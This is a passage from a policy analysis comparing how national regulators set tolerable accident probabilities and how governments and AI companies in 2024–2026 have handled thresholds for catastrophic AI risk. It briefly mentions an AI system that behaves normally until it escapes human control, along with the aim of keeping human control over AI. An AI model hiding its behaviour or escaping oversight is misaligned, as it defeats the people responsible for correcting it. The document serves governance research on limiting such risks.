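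Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, compare two ways to combine such parts. One follows specific scenarios from the attacker to the harm, like the July study. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on earlier ones and changes as new evidence arrives. The network handles linked steps better, but it becomes unwieldy as steps are added, and experts struggle to give good probabilities for all of them. Jackson and colleagues also describe a method, similar to the French probability classes, that puts each risk into a broad band and records the assumptions behind it.

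Much of the preparatory work is missing. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, much as aviation agencies use small height errors to estimate the chance of a collision. This could work for cyberattacks, because large ones often resemble small ones. It would work less well for an AI system that behaved normally until it escaped human control.

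### Ceilings, bands and shares of existing risk

Like the Dutch approach, Russell's proposal sets a risk limit above which a system is not allowed, whatever its benefits. Touzet and colleagues also describe a fixed risk tolerance that a regulator would check systems against before release, but they would add firm guarantees against the worst events, as the other industries they studied do.

Koessler and colleagues discuss the British bands as one option. The duty to keep reducing risk would apply even to companies whose estimates were already below the ceiling. But it would require putting a monetary value on preventing a catastrophe, and the cost test would be only as reliable as the estimate of how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

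Their main recommendation is closer to American reactor regulation. It would use a capability threshold as a proxy for the limit on risk, as the NRC uses core damage frequency as a proxy for its health goals. But the NRC can convert core damage frequency into a risk of death with one multiplication, and there is no agreed figure for converting a model's test score into a probability of catastrophe. Without one, a capability threshold is more like the German reference accident, which has no frequency attached.

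The NRC set its limit at 0.1 percent of the risks people already face, and none of these proposals sets one that way. The closest is the July study's threshold for AI research, which compares progress with an existing trend. The study measures that trend over a fixed past period, much as the NRC keeps using its older accident rate, because comparison with a baseline that rose with progress might never show that the limit had been crossed.

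## What governments have agreed on severe AI risk, and the forms a common target could take

Researchers have proposed limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe, but no government has adopted one. Official agreements and laws describe the harms they cover, and some specify how many deaths count as a catastrophe. They leave companies to decide what probability of such harm is acceptable.

### Commitments and laws, 2024 to 2025

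At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks, or policies for measuring and controlling the dangers of their models. According to the UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, each framework would explain when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. A company that could not keep a risk below its threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company set its own thresholds, though governments could comment on them.

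In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and to decide when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands signed, but China did not. The wording allows a threshold to be expressed as a probability, but the signatories have not published a common threshold of any kind.

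The EU came closest to requiring an explicit decision about acceptable risk. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that the code obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under the code, a company defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, mainly by what a model can do. It then has to justify treating risk within those tiers as acceptable, leave a safety margin, and hold back a model that doesn't meet this standard. It may estimate the probability of harm but doesn't have to.

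California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to Anterola and colleagues. In California the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which is the closest the law comes to specifying a probability. HSE's criterion for major industrial sites uses almost the same size of accident but also sets a maximum frequency.

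California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaches its own framework. This makes the framework somewhat enforceable, but it also encourages companies to write vague frameworks, because specific commitments are easier to breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it's legally unclear what would count as a breach.

China's official document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The revised version grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and warns against loss of control. The grades are in words, although China does set compulsory numerical limits for chemical plants. Ziosi and colleagues list the framework with the EU code and American guidance as regional efforts, and warn that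 separate initiatives could diverge over which rules apply where.

### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Dutch, German and Singaporean leaders signed the call, but the United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories.

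Eight days later President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Its main steps are internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The auditor is to check whether a company's controls work, and a company could pass with any level of remaining risk.

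On 9 November a meeting hosted by President Macron produced the Paris Call. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format, and early warning of serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down their models. The areas of consensus in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include rigorous evaluation standards and a predictable regulatory framework, but not a level of risk. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part. Stanciuc counts six countries, while the Dutch government lists nine, including Britain and Japan.

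Later in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about near misses. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he called for common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate risks. He also said that technologies such as aviation and nuclear energy had earned trust because states held their makers to account.

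Britain wants a G20 agreement in 2027. Its central principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposed deal the Manchester Compact and lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks as its contents. "Always" would imply that the permitted probability of losing control is zero, a standard no regulator in this comparison has set for a factory or reactor. Britain also could not show that a company meets that standard. Its AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*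 (2026).

### How companies fill the gap

Governments have left the probability open, so only the companies' frameworks could specify it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these frameworks, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk the company will accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

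Companies define their thresholds for cyberattacks differently. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's, which applies when a model gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is a risk threshold, but it specifies neither the probability nor the size of the harm. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching DeepMind's. Anthropic postponed a decision on a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, though it still tests models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

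Some company leaders now want governments to set limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory risk assessments and suggested that governments could block the training or release of a model. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. None of the company leaders proposed a tolerable probability of harm.

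### One probability for everyone

A common target would have to deal with four differences between national systems: what happens when someone exceeds the number, whose deaths count, how far anyone can trust the calculation, and how much rarer larger accidents must be. The simplest target is a single absolute probability. For example, states could agree that the chance of an AI-caused event that kills a million people must not exceed 1 in a million per year.

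This target allows one expected death per year. If the victims could be anyone on Earth, each person's risk would be

1 in a million × (1 million / 8 billion) = 1.25 in 10 billion per year

If the event instead killed everyone in one city of a million people, each resident's risk would be 1 in a million. The table applies the national rules for industrial sites and reactors to both cases.

| System | Victims spread across the world | Victims all in one city | Rule for the size of the accident |
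|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1/8,000 of the limit for homes | Exactly at the limit | A billion times the FN guide |
| Britain | 1/8,000 of the "broadly acceptable" level | Exactly at that level | 100 times the line HSE once used |
| United States | 1/4,000 of the reactor goal for prompt death | Twice the goal | None |
| China | 1/2,400 of the limit for a new plant beside a town | 3.3 times the limit | The 2011 graph ends at 1,000 deaths |

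The target is either very strict or far too loose, depending on which national rule a government applies. The result varies even within Britain. HSE's criterion for 50 deaths would allow the event 200 times as often as the target does, while ONR's levels for nuclear sites would put the target in the middle band.

Dutch regulators could accept an absolute number as a ceiling, as they already do for chemical plants, but they would want one prescribed method of calculation, and nobody has one for AI. British regulators could accept the number as the upper limit of a band, but would resist any suggestion that a company that meets it need not reduce risk further. American regulators could use it to judge their own rules, as the NRC does, but would resist refusing a licence based on a calculated probability. China has put numbers into compulsory standards before, but its limits depend on who lives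 near the plant, and a model that people can use online has no equivalent local population.

The nearest precedent for a common AI target is the core damage figure for new nuclear reactors. States gave that figure different legal force, so they could probably adopt an AI target only if each state could decide its legal force.

Even if all four agreed on the number and its force, they would still have to settle several matters:

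- The number could apply to each model, each company or the whole world.
- When a criminal uses a model in an attack that might have happened anyway, states would have to decide how much of the risk to assign to the AI.
- The target does not cover an event that kills 900,000 people. Extending it to smaller events requires a slope. A line with slope −1 through the target would allow an event with 50 or more deaths once every 50 years. A line with slope −2 would allow 400 of them every year.

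The third problem is that a steep line drawn through one very large accident is far too loose for small ones. States would need either a second number for events of the size covered by California's law or a line with a cap.

Experience couldn't show whether anyone met the target. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000 per year, a thousand times the target, there would still be a 90 percent chance of a century without such an event.

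### A shared floor

A floor is a minimum standard of protection that every state accepts and any state may exceed. Anterola and colleagues propose company thresholds that work this way. Auditors could use them to compare companies now, and they would be enforced only once a body has the power to do so.

This form deals best with differences over how strict to be. The Dutch could keep a steeper rule for large accidents, just as they keep a stricter core damage limit for reactors. In Britain, the floor would resemble the upper boundary of the country's risk bands, and companies would still have to reduce risk further as far as was reasonably practicable. Companies also have a reason to want a floor. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework protects society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

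The United States would probably object to the cost. Sacks's objection applies to any floor that requires audits and formal assessments of every developer, although a floor limited to the most capable models would avoid much of it. China might ask for a looser floor for existing models, just as it sets looser limits for existing chemical plants. The Swiss proposal on nuclear safety failed largely over existing reactors. Existing systems should be a smaller obstacle for AI, because companies replace models far more often than utilities replace reactors and can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. However, nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

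The common safety target for European railways is the best precedent, but nearly every country met it from the start, so it required little improvement. States negotiating a minimum safety standard for AI would have the same incentive to choose one that their own companies already meet. A state would gain little from setting a stricter one, because a model released under a laxer regime can still harm its people, for example by contributing to a pandemic. Stricter national limits work better for local hazards such as chlorine stores, which the Netherlands can refuse to permit.

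### A share of an existing risk

The NRC's goals are for a reactor to add no more than 0.1 percent to the risks that people living nearby already face. If governments used this method for AI, they would not have to justify an absolute number, but they would have to choose which existing risk to use as the baseline.

If governments chose fatal accidents as the baseline, the NRC's goal for prompt death near a reactor would become the goal for AI. Applied worldwide, it would allow 4,000 expected deaths per year, equivalent to an event that kills a million people once every 250 years. This is 4,000 times looser than the absolute target above.

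That goal ignores how many people die together, so disasters of the same size are a better comparison. Four influenza and coronavirus pandemics since 1918 have each killed about a million people or more, roughly one every 25 years. A limit of 0.1 percent of that rate would allow an AI-caused event of that size once in 25,000 years. This is 100 times stricter than the first version but 40 times looser than the absolute target. If governments added wars to the baseline, the allowance would rise.

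The method fits American practice best. The Dutch and British would recognise the reasoning, since both compared their numbers with everyday risks, but both then fixed a number and stopped adjusting it. Chinese limits are also fixed numbers, so Chinese regulators would probably want to convert the share into one. Kim and Kim's comparison suggests that the method works across countries for reactors. A shared baseline would be even easier to find for pandemics, because they affect the whole world.

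The main danger is that the baseline could move. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies already measure their models' risk relative to competitors, and a state might similarly argue that its companies add little to the risk other countries' models have created. Governments could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a date before frontier AI existed, as the NRC in effect fixed the accident rate it uses as a baseline.

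### A measurable stand-in

Most official activity points towards a fourth form, a threshold that evaluators can test, unlike a probability. The leaders who signed the September call want states to meet when models cross capability thresholds. The EU code defines risk tiers mainly by capability, and China's framework takes a system's level of intelligence into account. OpenAI's proposal also relies on capability thresholds.

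The most detailed version is an American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), under which the government's standards agency, nuclear laboratories, and security and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They are modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, neither of which depends on calculating a probability for each site.

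This form would suit regulators who distrust calculated risks. British inspectors already start from good practice rather than frequencies, and the NRC already uses stand-ins for its risk goals. Since 2024 the Dutch have relied more on maps of how far an accident could reach. The Dutch might still object that two models at the same capability level can impose different risks, which conflicts with their promise of equal protection. American regulators would watch for stand-ins stricter than the goals they represent, because the NRC gave up on its definition of a "large release" for that reason. China could fit capability levels into its existing grades, but would have to accept tests that other states can check.

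Reactor safety targets are a good precedent for the form a common AI target could take. But regulators agreed on how rare a large radioactive release should be without agreeing on what counts as one. An AI target could have the same problem, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disagree on what counts as a dangerous ability to launch cyberattacks.

A stand-in also shifts the dispute about probability to how strong the safeguards must be. Suppose states agree on a test, and a model crosses the threshold. To meet the absolute target above, an expert who thinks the model would have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a million deaths without safeguards would demand safeguards that remove 99.9 percent of the risk. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 would accept 90 percent. Under the American proposal, government agencies would decide the required strength once for each hazard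 level, whereas under the Seoul commitments and the EU code, each company decides it for itself.
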